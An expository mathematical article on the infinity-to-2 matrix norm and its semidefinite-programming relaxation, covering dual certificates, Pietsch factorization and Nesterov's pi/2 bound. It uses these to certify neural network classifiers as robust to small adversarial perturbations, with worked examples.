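# The infinity-to-2 norm and semidefinite relaxations for certifying neural network robustness

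## What does the infinity-to-2 norm measure?

The infinity-to-2 norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖∞→2, is the largest Euclidean length that the vector Ax can have when every entry of x lies between −1 and 1. The norm comes from functional analysis, and its use in machine learning is more recent. If each pixel of an image changes by at most ε, the output of a linear layer with weight matrix A can move by at most ε‖A‖∞→2. This bound is often enough to prove that the network's final answer stays the same.

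An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that changes the label a classifier assigns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to Biggio and colleagues, who approached it as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. These perturbations take little computation to find, although small random noise rarely produces one.

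Many defences have failed once someone wrote a better attack. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, note that many of the defences in papers accepted at one 2018 conference proved inadequate soon after the acceptances came out. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a checkable proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the classifier's answer at a given input. The certified radius is the size up to which the proof holds. The proof guarantees only that the answer is stable, so, as Brau and colleagues stress, a classifier that confidently mislabels an image can have a valid certificate for the wrong label.

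Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a vector. For the vector (3, −4), the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is 7, the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) is 5, and the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value) is 4. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change every coordinate at once by up to ε. In a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing each of the 1,024 pixels by 0.01 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm 0.01 but ℓ2 norm 0.01 × √1024 = 0.32. In general, the ℓ2 norm can be up to √n times the ℓ∞ norm, where n is the number of input coordinates, and this factor causes most of the difficulty with ℓ∞ perturbations.

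An operator norm compares the size of a matrix's output with the size of its input: ‖A‖p→q is the largest value of ‖Ax‖q over all x with ‖x‖p ≤ 1. With p = q = 2 this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of A, which standard software computes quickly. With p = ∞ and q = 2 it is

‖A‖∞→2 = max ‖Ax‖₂ over all x with −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Keeping the same inputs but adding up the absolute values of the output gives the infinity-to-1 norm, ‖A‖∞→1.

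The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, is the corresponding quantity for functions that need not be linear. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) allows different norms for the input and the output, which it describes as non-standard in mathematics but useful for certification. For a linear layer that sends x to Ax + b, the constant b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the Lipschitz constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is exactly ‖A‖∞→2. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) makes the point for projections. No perturbation of size δ moves the projected point farther than δ times the norm, and for every point some perturbation of that size moves it exactly that far.

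The norm is usually no longer an exact measure when a nonlinear map follows the linear one. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, place a classifier with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L_C after a linear first layer W, and bound the Lipschitz constant of the pair from above by L_C·‖W‖∞→2. This bound can be too large, because the classifier may not be sensitive to the direction in which W stretches its input most.

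### Signs, quadratic forms and duality

The maximum of ‖Ax‖₂ over the cube is always attained at a corner, where every entry of x is −1 or 1. If every entry except xᵢ is fixed, ‖Ax‖₂² is a quadratic in xᵢ whose leading coefficient is the squared length of the i-th column of A. Its graph is therefore an upward-opening parabola or, if the column is zero, a constant, and in both cases it reaches its maximum over [−1, 1] at an endpoint. Moving each coordinate in turn to the endpoint with the larger value thus turns any x in the cube into a vector of signs without ever shortening Ax.

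That leaves 2ⁿ candidates, only half of which need checking because x and −x give the same length. For 1,024 pixels, half is about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. Computing the norm is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient exact method for general matrices. Gittens and Tropp (2009) note both this hardness and the fact about signs in *Error Bounds for Random Matrix Approximation Schemes*.

For example, let A have rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). The sign vector (1, 1) gives the output (4, 2), of length √20 ≈ 4.47, and (1, −1) gives (2, −2), of length √8 ≈ 2.83. The norm is the larger length, so ‖A‖∞→2 = √20.

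Squaring removes the square root and leaves a quadratic form:

‖A‖²∞→2 = max xᵀAᵀAx over all x with entries ±1.

The matrix AᵀA is positive semidefinite (PSD) because it is symmetric and xᵀAᵀAx, the squared length of Ax, is never negative. For any PSD matrix M, the maximum of xᵀMx over sign vectors x also equals ‖M‖∞→1. The infinity-to-1 norm is the maximum of yᵀMx over sign vectors x and y chosen separately, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds yᵀMx by the geometric mean of yᵀMy and xᵀMx, so choosing them separately does not increase the maximum. Hence ‖A‖²∞→2 = ‖AᵀA‖∞→1. An orthogonal projection Π satisfies ΠᵀΠ = Π, so the identity becomes ‖Π‖²∞→2 = ‖Π‖∞→1, the form used in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020).

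A second identity moves the problem from inputs to outputs. The length of a vector w is the largest value of uᵀw over unit vectors u. Therefore

‖A‖∞→2 = max over x and u of uᵀAx = max over u of ‖Aᵀu‖₁ = ‖Aᵀ‖2→1.

The middle step holds because, for a fixed u, the best x has the signs of Aᵀu as its entries. Each unit vector u defines a feature, a weighted combination of the layer's outputs, and the entries of Aᵀu are that feature's weights on the individual pixels. An attacker who may shift every pixel by ε can shift the feature by ε times the sum of the absolute values of these weights. The infinity-to-2 norm is the largest such sum over all unit vectors u. In the small example, the largest sum comes from u = (4, 2)/√20, whose pixel weights (12, 8)/√20 again add up to √20.

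### Elementary bounds

Two bounds on the norm need no optimisation. To get the lower bound, choose each sign by an independent fair coin flip. The product xᵢxⱼ then averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are equal, so xᵀAᵀAx averages to the sum of the diagonal entries of AᵀA. This equals the sum of the squared entries of A, which is the square of the Frobenius norm ‖A‖F. At least one sign vector x gives a value no smaller than this average, so ‖A‖F ≤ ‖A‖∞→2.

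For the upper one, a sign vector has Euclidean length √n, and A cannot stretch it by more than the spectral norm ‖A‖2→2. Together:

‖A‖F ≤ ‖A‖∞→2 ≤ √n · ‖A‖2→2.

For the matrix above, the three numbers are 3.74, 4.47 and 4.61. Steunou and colleagues also give bounds from the columns of the matrix. The norm is at least the length of the longest column, which is never better than the Frobenius bound, and at most the sum of the column lengths, which is 5.24 here. Which upper bound is tighter depends on the matrix. For the n-by-n identity matrix, the true value is √n, which equals the spectral bound (√n times the spectral norm), while the column lengths sum to n. For a matrix whose only non-zero column has length 1, the sum of the column lengths is exact and the spectral bound is too large by a factor of √n.

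The ratio of the spectral upper bound to the Frobenius lower bound is √(n/s), where s = ‖A‖F²/‖A‖²2→2 is the stable rank, roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts strongly. When the columns are orthonormal, s equals n and the two bounds are equal. Tropp (2008) notes in *Column Subset Selection, Matrix Factorization, and Eigenvalue Optimization* that the upper bound can be attained, so no smaller factor works for every matrix. But for a layer with 1,000 inputs and stable rank 10, the upper bound is ten times the lower bound, which is far too wide a gap for certification.

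For an orthogonal projection from n dimensions onto r dimensions, the Frobenius norm is √r and the spectral norm is 1, so the infinity-to-2 norm lies between √r and √n. For projections used on real data, it can fall well inside that range. In the 2019 paper, Awasthi and colleagues represented the colour channels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in a cosine basis with 1,024 coordinates and projected each channel onto 200 dimensions. The projections kept more than 99% of the signal and had norms between 19 and 21, compared with elementary bounds of 14.1 and 32.

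### A projection onto one direction

The rank-one case shows what the norm responds to. Let v be a vector of Euclidean length 1 and consider the projection vvᵀ, which sends x to (vᵀx)v. The output has length |vᵀx|. The best choice of x copies the signs of v, so

‖vvᵀ‖∞→2 = ‖v‖₁.

If v has a single non-zero coordinate, the norm is 1. If every entry equals 1/√n, the norm is n · (1/√n) = √n. A vector spread evenly over k coordinates gives √k. With 1,024 pixels, the worst case ranges from 1, for a feature that depends on one pixel, to 32, for a feature that measures overall brightness, which an attacker can change by shifting every pixel in the same direction. The spectral and Frobenius norms of vvᵀ are both 1 for every such v. Both elementary bounds are therefore attained within this family, but neither depends on which v we have.

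By the duality identity, the norm of a projection is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace. When the subspace has more than one dimension, this can be larger than the ℓ1 norm of every vector in a basis, so checking that each basis vector has a small ℓ1 norm is not enough. Awasthi and colleagues consider subspaces whose basis vectors occupy separate blocks of coordinates. Suppose there are four such unit vectors, each flat on its own block of 256 out of 1,024 coordinates. Each has ℓ1 norm 16. Their sum, divided by 2 to restore unit length, is flat on all 1,024 coordinates and has ℓ1 norm 32, so the norm of the projection is 32.

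### The margin rule

A classifier usually computes one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Write F(x) for the vector of scores, and suppose that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε moves this vector by at most Lε in Euclidean length. Let c be the winning class and j any other. The gap between their scores is (e_c − e_j)ᵀF(x), where e_c is the vector with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. When the input changes, the gap changes by at most

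‖e_c − e_j‖₂ · Lε = √2 · Lε,

again by Cauchy–Schwarz. So the answer is safe whenever √2 · Lε is smaller than the gap between the top two scores, and dividing that gap by √2 · L gives a certified radius.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the rule for ℓ2 perturbations, but the factor √2 depends only on the norm used to measure the change in the scores, so the same argument works for ℓ∞ perturbations. Luo and colleagues state a version that uses the same norm for inputs and scores. Its factor for ℓ∞ perturbations is 2, because the Lipschitz constant then limits the largest change in any single score, and two scores can each change by that much in opposite directions. The two Lipschitz constants differ, so using one with the other's factor gives a wrong radius.

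The two outputs of the earlier matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), can be treated as the scores of two classes. At x = (1, 0.2) the scores are 3.2 and 0.4, a gap of 2.8. With L = √20, the certified radius is 2.8/(√2 · √20) ≈ 0.443. Using the spectral bound of 4.61 for L instead would give 0.430, and using the column sum of 5.24 would give 0.378. The true radius is 2.8/4 = 0.7, because the difference between the two rows, (3, −1), has ℓ1 norm 4, so a perturbation of size ε can shrink the gap by at most 4ε.

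The margin rule therefore causes most of the shortfall. The perturbation that moves the scores farthest pushes both inputs in the same direction, but the one that closes the gap between the scores pushes the inputs in opposite directions. Steunou and colleagues show that the exact radius for a purely linear classifier can be computed from its weights, so the norm isn't needed in that case. The norm becomes useful when a nonlinear classifier follows the linear layer, where the direction that changes the classification can differ from one input to the next. Tsuzuku and colleagues recover part of the shortfall with a pairwise version of the rule. If the network ends in a linear layer with weight rows w_c and w_j, they bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer and replace √2 with ‖w_c − w_j‖₂.

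Overestimating L shrinks the certified radius but leaves the proof sound, whereas underestimating it can certify inputs that an attacker is able to flip. Trying millions of sign vectors and keeping the largest result therefore can't certify robustness, because it gives only a lower bound on ‖A‖∞→2, however close that bound is.

So far, each sign vector has represented a perturbation of the input, with one sign per pixel. Sign vectors can also represent which of a network's hidden units are on or off. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer by maximising over all on/off patterns, after a change of variables that maps "off" to −1 and "on" to 1. Here n is the number of hidden units instead of pixels, and an infinity-to-2 problem arises even when the input perturbation is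 measured in the ℓ2 norm.

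## How does a semidefinite program bound the norm?

A certificate needs a proven upper bound on the squared norm, which is the maximum of xᵀAᵀAx over all sign vectors x. A semidefinite program (SDP), which optimises a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices, gives such a bound without searching through the sign vectors. It also yields a short proof that anyone can check without rerunning the solver. Below, M stands for AᵀA and aᵢ for the i-th column of A.

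### Why not compute the norm exactly?

Listing the sign vectors works only when there are very few of them. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of exhaustive search over the hidden units of small networks trained on handwritten digits. With 16 units, which have 65,536 on/off patterns, the search took 4.8 seconds. They give the time for 64 units only as more than 20 hours, but at the 16-unit rate it would be about 43 million years.

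The norm is NP-hard to compute because it includes the maximum cut problem (Max-Cut), a well-known graph problem, as a special case. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix p-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, turn any graph into a matrix with one column per vertex and one row per edge. Each row has 1 in the column of one of the edge's endpoints, −1 in the column of the other, and zeros elsewhere.

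A sign vector x now divides the vertices into a +1 group and a −1 group. The row for the edge between vertices i and j outputs xᵢ − xⱼ, which is 0 if the two vertices are in the same group and ±2 if they are not. Each edge between the groups therefore adds 4 to the squared length of the output, so

‖A‖²∞→2 = 4 × (the number of edges in a maximum cut).

An algorithm that could compute the norm of every matrix could also solve Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. Max-Cut is also NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy, and Hendrickx and Olshevsky use this to show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below 1/132 (about 0.76%) in the norm, even for matrices whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1. This is a worst-case result, so a particular weight matrix may well be easier, but the certificate still needs a proven bound on its norm.

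Local search is a quick way to estimate the norm, but the estimate can be too low. The search starts from some sign vector and flips one sign at a time for as long as the output gets longer. In a ring of four vertices, putting neighbouring vertices in opposite groups cuts all four edges, so the squared norm is 16 and the norm is 4. If the search starts with two neighbouring vertices in one group and the other two in the other, only two edges are cut, and moving any single vertex still leaves two edges cut. The search therefore stops at a squared value of 8, which gives an estimate of 2.83 instead of 4. Using that estimate in the margin rule would give a radius 41% too large.

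In a graph this small, restarting the search from other sign vectors would soon find the better cut. In a large graph, we can't tell from the search whether a better cut remains, which is why Awasthi and colleagues (2020) reject fast local optimisers.

### Replacing the sign vector with a matrix

The objective xᵀMx is the sum of Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs i and j, so it depends on x only through the products xᵢxⱼ. If we collect these products in the matrix X = xxᵀ, the objective becomes the sum of MᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, which equals the trace of MX and is linear in X.

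The matrix xxᵀ is PSD, its diagonal entries xᵢ² are all 1, and it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Conversely, any matrix with these properties equals xxᵀ for some sign vector x, so optimizing over these matrices is equivalent to the original problem.

All the difficulty is now in the rank condition. The average of two different matrices of the form xxᵀ has rank two, so the feasible matrices are 2ⁿ⁻¹ isolated points with nothing allowed in between. The other two conditions survive averaging, and together they describe a convex set. The relaxation keeps those two and drops the rank condition:

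maximise tr(AᵀAX) over all PSD matrices X with Xᵢᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Every sign vector still gives a feasible X with the same objective value as before, so the new maximum is at least ‖A‖²∞→2. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, presents this as the standard relaxation. Some papers require Xᵢᵢ = 1 instead of Xᵢᵢ ≤ 1. The optimum is the same, because raising a diagonal entry to 1 keeps X PSD and adds the nonnegative amount (1 − Xᵢᵢ)‖aᵢ‖₂² to the objective.

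For 1,024 pixels, X has 523,776 free off-diagonal entries. That is a large problem for a general-purpose solver, but the number of unknowns grows with the square of n rather than exponentially.

Geometrically, the SDP replaces each sign xᵢ with a unit vector vᵢ and maximises the sum of Mᵢⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ). This is because any PSD matrix X with ones on its diagonal can be written as Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ, where v₁, …, vₙ are unit vectors in at most n dimensions. In one dimension the only unit vectors are 1 and −1, so the SDP reduces to the original problem, as Wang and colleagues point out. In more dimensions the inner product of two unit vectors can take any value between −1 and 1. This extra freedom can raise the maximum when no choice of signs makes Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ non-negative for every pair of columns i and j.

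### Certificates from the dual

The exact maximum over X is an upper bound on the squared norm, but a solver that stops early may return a feasible X with a smaller value, possibly below the squared norm. Every feasible point of the dual problem has a value at or above that maximum, so it gives a valid upper bound.

To derive it, attach a price yᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint Xᵢᵢ ≤ 1. For any feasible X, the term yᵢ(1 − Xᵢᵢ) is non-negative, so

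tr(MX) ≤ tr(MX) + Σ yᵢ(1 − Xᵢᵢ) = Σ yᵢ − tr((diag(y) − M)X),

where diag(y) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of y. The trace of a product of two PSD matrices is never negative. Hence, if diag(y) − M is PSD, the right-hand side is at most Σ yᵢ. If it is not PSD, some PSD matrix X makes the right-hand side as large as one likes, and these prices give no bound. The best bound available this way is the solution of the dual SDP:

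minimise y₁ + … + yₙ subject to diag(y) − AᵀA being PSD.

The condition yᵢ ≥ 0 is omitted because it is redundant. The diagonal entries of a PSD matrix are nonnegative, so yᵢ ≥ ‖aᵢ‖₂² ≥ 0.

None of this derivation is needed to see that a given y is valid. Suppose that diag(y) − AᵀA is PSD and that every entry of x lies between −1 and 1. Then

‖Ax‖₂² = xᵀAᵀAx ≤ xᵀdiag(y)x = Σ yᵢxᵢ² ≤ Σ yᵢ.

The first inequality holds because diag(y) − AᵀA is PSD, and the second because xᵢ² ≤ 1. Such a vector y is a dual certificate. To check the bound without trusting the solver, one can form diag(y) − AᵀA, confirm that its smallest eigenvalue is not negative, and add up the entries of y.

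Numerical solvers often violate the constraint slightly. If the smallest eigenvalue is −η, adding η to every yᵢ makes the certificate valid and raises the bound on the squared norm by nη, which is about 0.001 for 1,024 inputs and η = 10⁻⁶. Tropp uses the same correction to show that an approximate solution of the program is good enough.

The primal and dual optima are equal. Wang and colleagues derive this from Slater's condition, which holds here because the identity matrix is positive definite and satisfies the constraints. So when the best certificate exceeds the squared norm, the whole excess comes from dropping the rank condition.

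At the optimum, the product of X and diag(y) − M is the zero matrix. Tropp uses the diagonal of this product to recover the dual solution from the primal one, as yᵢ = (MX)ᵢᵢ. The same formula gives a quick test for a sign vector x found by a heuristic. Setting X = xxᵀ gives yᵢ = xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ, and these values sum to ‖Ax‖₂². If diag(y) − M is PSD, then y is a certificate that no sign vector gives a larger value of ‖Ax‖₂ than x.

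On the ring of four vertices, the alternating cut gives y = (4, 4, 4, 4). This passes the test and proves that the squared norm is 16. The cut where local search got stuck gives y = (2, 2, 2, 2), which fails. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that a better cut exists, because the best sign vector also fails whenever the relaxation is not exact.

### A weighted norm that dominates ‖Ax‖

A dual certificate is really a statement about all vectors x, not only those in the cube:

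‖Ax‖₂ ≤ √(y₁x₁² + … + yₙxₙ²).

The right-hand side is a Euclidean norm that gives coordinate i the weight yᵢ. Unlike ‖Ax‖₂, it is trivial to maximise over the cube, because it equals √(Σ yᵢ) at every corner. The dual SDP minimises this value over all weights for which the weighted norm is never smaller than ‖Ax‖₂.

Geometrically, each choice of weights gives an axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains the cube and passes through all its corners. Maximising ‖Ax‖₂ over an ellipsoid is an easy eigenvalue problem, and the result is an upper bound on the maximum over the cube. The SDP finds the ellipsoid that gives the smallest bound.

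With equal weights, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius √n. The smallest c for which cI − AᵀA is PSD is the square of the spectral norm. Setting every yᵢ to this value gives a total of n‖A‖²2→2, whose square root is √n · ‖A‖2→2. This is the spectral bound from the elementary estimates, so the SDP bound is never worse.

The bound from the column lengths is also a dual certificate. Let C be the sum of the column lengths and set yᵢ = C‖aᵢ‖₂. By the triangle inequality and then Cauchy–Schwarz,

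‖Ax‖₂² ≤ (Σ ‖aᵢ‖₂|xᵢ|)² ≤ C · Σ ‖aᵢ‖₂xᵢ² = Σ yᵢxᵢ²,

so this y is feasible, and its entries add up to C². The SDP is therefore at least as tight as both elementary upper bounds on every matrix, and there is no need to work out which of the two suits the matrix better.

For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), those bounds were 4.61 and 5.24, while the norm is √20 ≈ 4.47. Here AᵀA has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5), and the weights y = (12, 8) leave the difference

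diag(y) − AᵀA = [3, −3; −3, 3].

Its quadratic form is 3(x₁ − x₂)², which is never negative. The weights add up to 20, the squared norm, so the bound is exact. The bound is exact for every matrix with two columns, because setting yᵢ = Mᵢᵢ + |M₁₂| always gives a feasible certificate whose total equals the squared norm. The SDP bound can therefore differ from the norm only when the matrix has at least three columns.

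### Two worked examples

Let A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged. Every sign vector gives an output of squared length 4 + 1 = 5. The spectral norm is 2, so the spectral bound on the squared norm is 2 × 2² = 8. This bound is too large because it is computed as if A doubled both inputs.

The SDP allows a separate weight for each input. Since AᵀA = diag(4, 1), setting y = (4, 1) makes diag(y) − AᵀA the zero matrix, which is PSD, and the weights sum to 5. In the primal, every PSD matrix X with ones on the diagonal has tr(AᵀAX) = 4 + 1 = 5, so the primal and dual values are equal.

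The SDP is exact in this way whenever the columns of A are orthogonal, because AᵀA is then diagonal and yᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖₂² works. The SDP bound can be much tighter than the spectral bound. Suppose that A has 1,000 orthogonal columns, one of length 10 and the rest of length 1. The squared norm is 100 + 999 = 1,099, which equals the SDP bound, while the spectral bound is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. After taking square roots, the bounds on the norm are about 33.2 and 316.

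The other example is the simplest in which the SDP's value itself exceeds the squared norm. Let the columns of A be three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another. They add up to zero, so giving all three the same sign produces the zero vector. Giving one of them the opposite sign produces a vector of length 2. For example, a₁ + a₂ = −a₃, so a₁ + a₂ − a₃ = −2a₃. These are the only cases up to an overall change of sign, so the squared norm is 4.

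The inner product of any two columns is −1/2, so the objective is

xᵀAᵀAx = 3 − (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

The objective is largest when as many pairs of signs as possible differ. At least two of any three signs must agree, so the sum in brackets is at least −1. But three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise inner products of −1/2, which lowers the sum to −3/2 and raises the objective to 4.5. The corresponding matrix X has ones on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, so it happens to equal AᵀA.

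The weights y = (3/2, 3/2, 3/2) certify a matching upper bound on the SDP value. Every entry of diag(y) − AᵀA is then 1/2, so its quadratic form is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², which is never negative. The weights sum to 4.5, so the SDP overestimates the squared norm by 12.5% and the norm by about 6% (2.12 instead of 2). Because the weights are equal, the SDP is no better than the spectral bound here.

This example is equivalent to Max-Cut on a triangle, because AᵀA for the triangle's edge-vertex matrix A is twice the matrix above. The squared norm of A is 8, since a cut can separate at most two of the three edges, and the SDP gives 9. Both values are twice those for the three plane vectors. In terms of edges, the SDP gives an upper bound of 2.25 on the maximum cut, which is 2. Gasnikov and colleagues analyse a family with n evenly spread directions in the plane, and the n = 3 case is this example with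 one vector reversed.

The gap depends on the inputs being real numbers, as pixel values are. Gupta, Misra and Ray (2023), in *On a variant of the Grothendieck inequality and estimates on tensor product norms*, prove that with complex scalars the relaxation is exact for up to three inputs. The triangle example makes this plausible, because complex numbers of absolute value 1 are unit vectors in the plane, so three complex inputs 120 degrees apart can achieve the value 4.5.

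### The 2-summing norm and Pietsch factorization

The optimal value of the SDP was familiar to functional analysts under another name. The 2-summing norm of a linear map, in the definition that Gupta and colleagues give, concerns finite lists of inputs instead of single ones. For the map x ↦ Ax from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, it is the smallest constant C such that every finite list of vectors x₁, x₂, … satisfies

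Σₖ ‖Axₖ‖₂² ≤ C² · max over u of Σₖ (uᵀxₖ)²,

where u ranges over the vectors whose absolute entries add up to at most 1.

Let X = Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ, so that the left-hand side is tr(AᵀAX). The right-hand side is convex in u, so its maximum occurs where u has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. If that entry is the i-th, the right-hand side is the sum over k of the squared i-th entries of the xₖ, which is the i-th diagonal entry of X. The maximum is therefore the largest diagonal entry of X. Every PSD matrix is a sum of this kind, so C² is the maximum of tr(AᵀAX) over PSD matrices X with diagonal entries at most 1. The optimal value of the SDP is therefore the square of the 2-summing norm.

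The relaxation lets an attacker use one or more perturbations that share one budget at each pixel, and it adds up the squared movements they cause. The infinity-to-2 norm is the special case with a single perturbation.

The dual has a counterpart in functional analysis too. A Pietsch factorization writes A as a product TD, where D is diagonal with non-negative entries dᵢ whose squares add up to 1. For every x in the cube, ‖Dx‖₂ is at most 1, and so

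‖Ax‖₂ = ‖TDx‖₂ ≤ ‖T‖2→2 · ‖Dx‖₂ ≤ ‖T‖2→2.

Any such factorization therefore bounds the infinity-to-2 norm by a spectral norm. Tropp proves that, for a given D, a factor T with ‖T‖2→2 ≤ α exists exactly when α²D² − AᵀA is PSD. Setting yᵢ = α²dᵢ² turns this condition into the constraint of the dual SDP, and the entries of y add up to α². So dᵢ² is input i's share of the total dual weight, and the smallest possible ‖T‖2→2 is the square root of the SDP's optimal value.

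For A = diag(2, 1), the weights (4, 1) give D = diag(2, 1)/√5, and T is √5 times the identity. D rescales the inputs so that T stretches them all equally, which removes the looseness in the original spectral bound. In general, the SDP bound is the smallest spectral bound that any such rescaling can give.

Factorizations of this type were a standard tool long before anyone connected them with semidefinite programming. *Grothendieck's Theorem, past and present* (2011) describes the factorization of maps from spaces like ℓ∞ into Euclidean space as the "little" version of Alexander Grothendieck's 1953 theorem, and says it is much easier to prove than the full theorem. But Tropp notes that the usual proof is an abstract separation argument that doesn't show how to find D. Tropp recast the search for D as a convex optimisation problem and found that its dual was the SDP that Michel Goemans and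 David Williamson had made famous for Max-Cut.

Tropp wanted the factorization for a different problem, choosing many columns of a matrix that together have a small spectral norm. Since the squares dᵢ² add up to 1, at most half of the n columns can have dᵢ² above 2/n. Discarding those columns leaves at least n/2 columns, which together have spectral norm at most √(2/n) · ‖T‖2→2. This bound is more useful the closer ‖T‖2→2 is to the infinity-to-2 norm, and for the best factorization of a real matrix, ‖T‖2→2 is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times that norm.

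## How loose can the bound be?

For every real matrix A, whatever its size, the optimal value of the SDP satisfies

‖A‖²∞→2 ≤ SDP ≤ (π/2) · ‖A‖²∞→2.

The bound on the squared norm is therefore at most 57% too large, and the bound on the norm at most 25% too large, because √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. A certified radius is inversely proportional to the norm used to compute it, so using the SDP bound instead of the exact norm reduces the radius by at most about 20%, since √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. If the exact norm would certify a radius of 0.0100 at some input, the SDP bound certifies at least 0.0079. The margin rule may reduce the radius further.

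Yurii Nesterov published the result in 1998, and Gasnikov and colleagues call it the π/2 theorem. The constant does not depend on the number of inputs, whereas each of the elementary upper bounds can be too large by a factor of √n.

### Rounding vectors back to signs

The proof turns the optimal SDP solution into a random sign vector and shows that this vector's objective value is high on average. As before, M stands for AᵀA, and the optimal X has entries Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ for some unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ. Let g be a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and let xᵢ be the sign of g·vᵢ. Then g defines a random hyperplane through the origin, and xᵢ records which side vᵢ is on. Goemans and Williamson had used the same rounding for Max-Cut.

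Consider two of the vectors, vᵢ and vⱼ, at an angle θ. Within the plane that contains them, the hyperplane appears as a line in a uniformly random direction, so it separates them with probability θ/π. The product xᵢxⱼ is −1 when they are separated and 1 otherwise, which gives an average of 1 − 2θ/π. Since θ = π/2 − arcsin(vᵢ·vⱼ), this average is

E[xᵢxⱼ] = (2/π) arcsin(Xᵢⱼ).

Let arcsin[X] be the matrix obtained by applying the arcsine to each entry of X. Adding up over all pairs gives

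E[xᵀMx] = (2/π) tr(M arcsin[X]).

It remains to compare this with tr(MX), the value of the SDP. An entry-by-entry comparison fails, because arcsin t is larger than t for positive t and smaller for negative t, and the entries of M can have either sign. The comparison works for whole matrices because arcsin[X] − X is PSD. To see this, expand the arcsine as a power series:

arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …

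Every coefficient is positive, and the series converges for |t| ≤ 1, which covers all the entries of X. So arcsin[X] − X is a sum, with positive weights, of the matrices whose entries are Xᵢⱼ³, Xᵢⱼ⁵ and so on. Each of these is PSD by the Schur product theorem: the entrywise product of two PSD matrices is PSD. This is true because if the two matrices have entries vᵢ·vⱼ and wᵢ·wⱼ, their entrywise product has entries (vᵢ·vⱼ)(wᵢ·wⱼ) = uᵢ·uⱼ, where uᵢ is the vector of all products of an entry of vᵢ with an entry of wᵢ.

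The trace of a product of two PSD matrices is never negative, so tr(M(arcsin[X] − X)) ≥ 0 and

E[xᵀMx] ≥ (2/π) tr(MX) = (2/π) · SDP.

At least one sign vector does as well as the average. Hence ‖A‖²∞→2 ≥ (2/π) · SDP, which is the theorem.

Only the last step uses the fact that M is PSD, but that condition can't be dropped. Gasnikov and colleagues note that the gap can grow like the logarithm of n for quadratic forms that also take negative values.

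Rounding often does much better than its proven guarantee. In the earlier example of three plane vectors at 120 degrees, the SDP value is 4.5 and the theorem guarantees an average of only 2.86. But a random line through the origin separates one vector from the other two, so every draw gives the true maximum of 4.

Rounding isn't needed for a certificate, but it takes little computation and limits how loose the certificate can be on a particular matrix. Each rounded vector x gives a lower bound ‖Ax‖₂ on the norm. If the certified bound is 21 and the best rounded vector reaches 20, the certificate is at most 5% too large. Gasnikov and colleagues bound the number of draws needed. Their formula implies that a single draw has at least a 2.7% chance of reaching 0.627 times the SDP value, just short of 2/π, so 170 draws will reach that level at least once with probability at least 99%.

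### How the gap grows to π/2

The SDP is exact for two inputs. For three, *Extreme Points, Positive Grothendieck Constants and Tensor Product Norms* (Gupta, Mal and colleagues, 2026) proves that the SDP bound on the squared norm is at most 9/8 times the true value. The three plane vectors attain this ratio.

Three inputs are manageable because the signs can conflict in only one way. The three products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ always multiply to 1. If M₁₂M₁₃M₂₃ is not negative, some choice of signs makes every term Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ non-negative, and the SDP can't give a larger value. If it is negative, at least one term must be negative, and the best choice of signs makes only the term with the smallest |Mᵢⱼ| negative. This yields an explicit formula for the norm, which Gupta and colleagues combine with a description of the extreme points of the two sets of matrices involved. They know of no comparable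 simplification for four or more inputs.

The gap approaches π/2 only when there are many inputs. Let the columns a₁, …, a_N of A be unit vectors spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions, with N much larger than d. By the duality identity, the norm is the maximum of Σ|uᵀaᵢ| over unit vectors u. Because the columns are evenly spread, every u gives nearly the same sum, N·m_d, where m_d is the average of |uᵀa| over points a on the sphere, so the squared norm is close to N²m_d².

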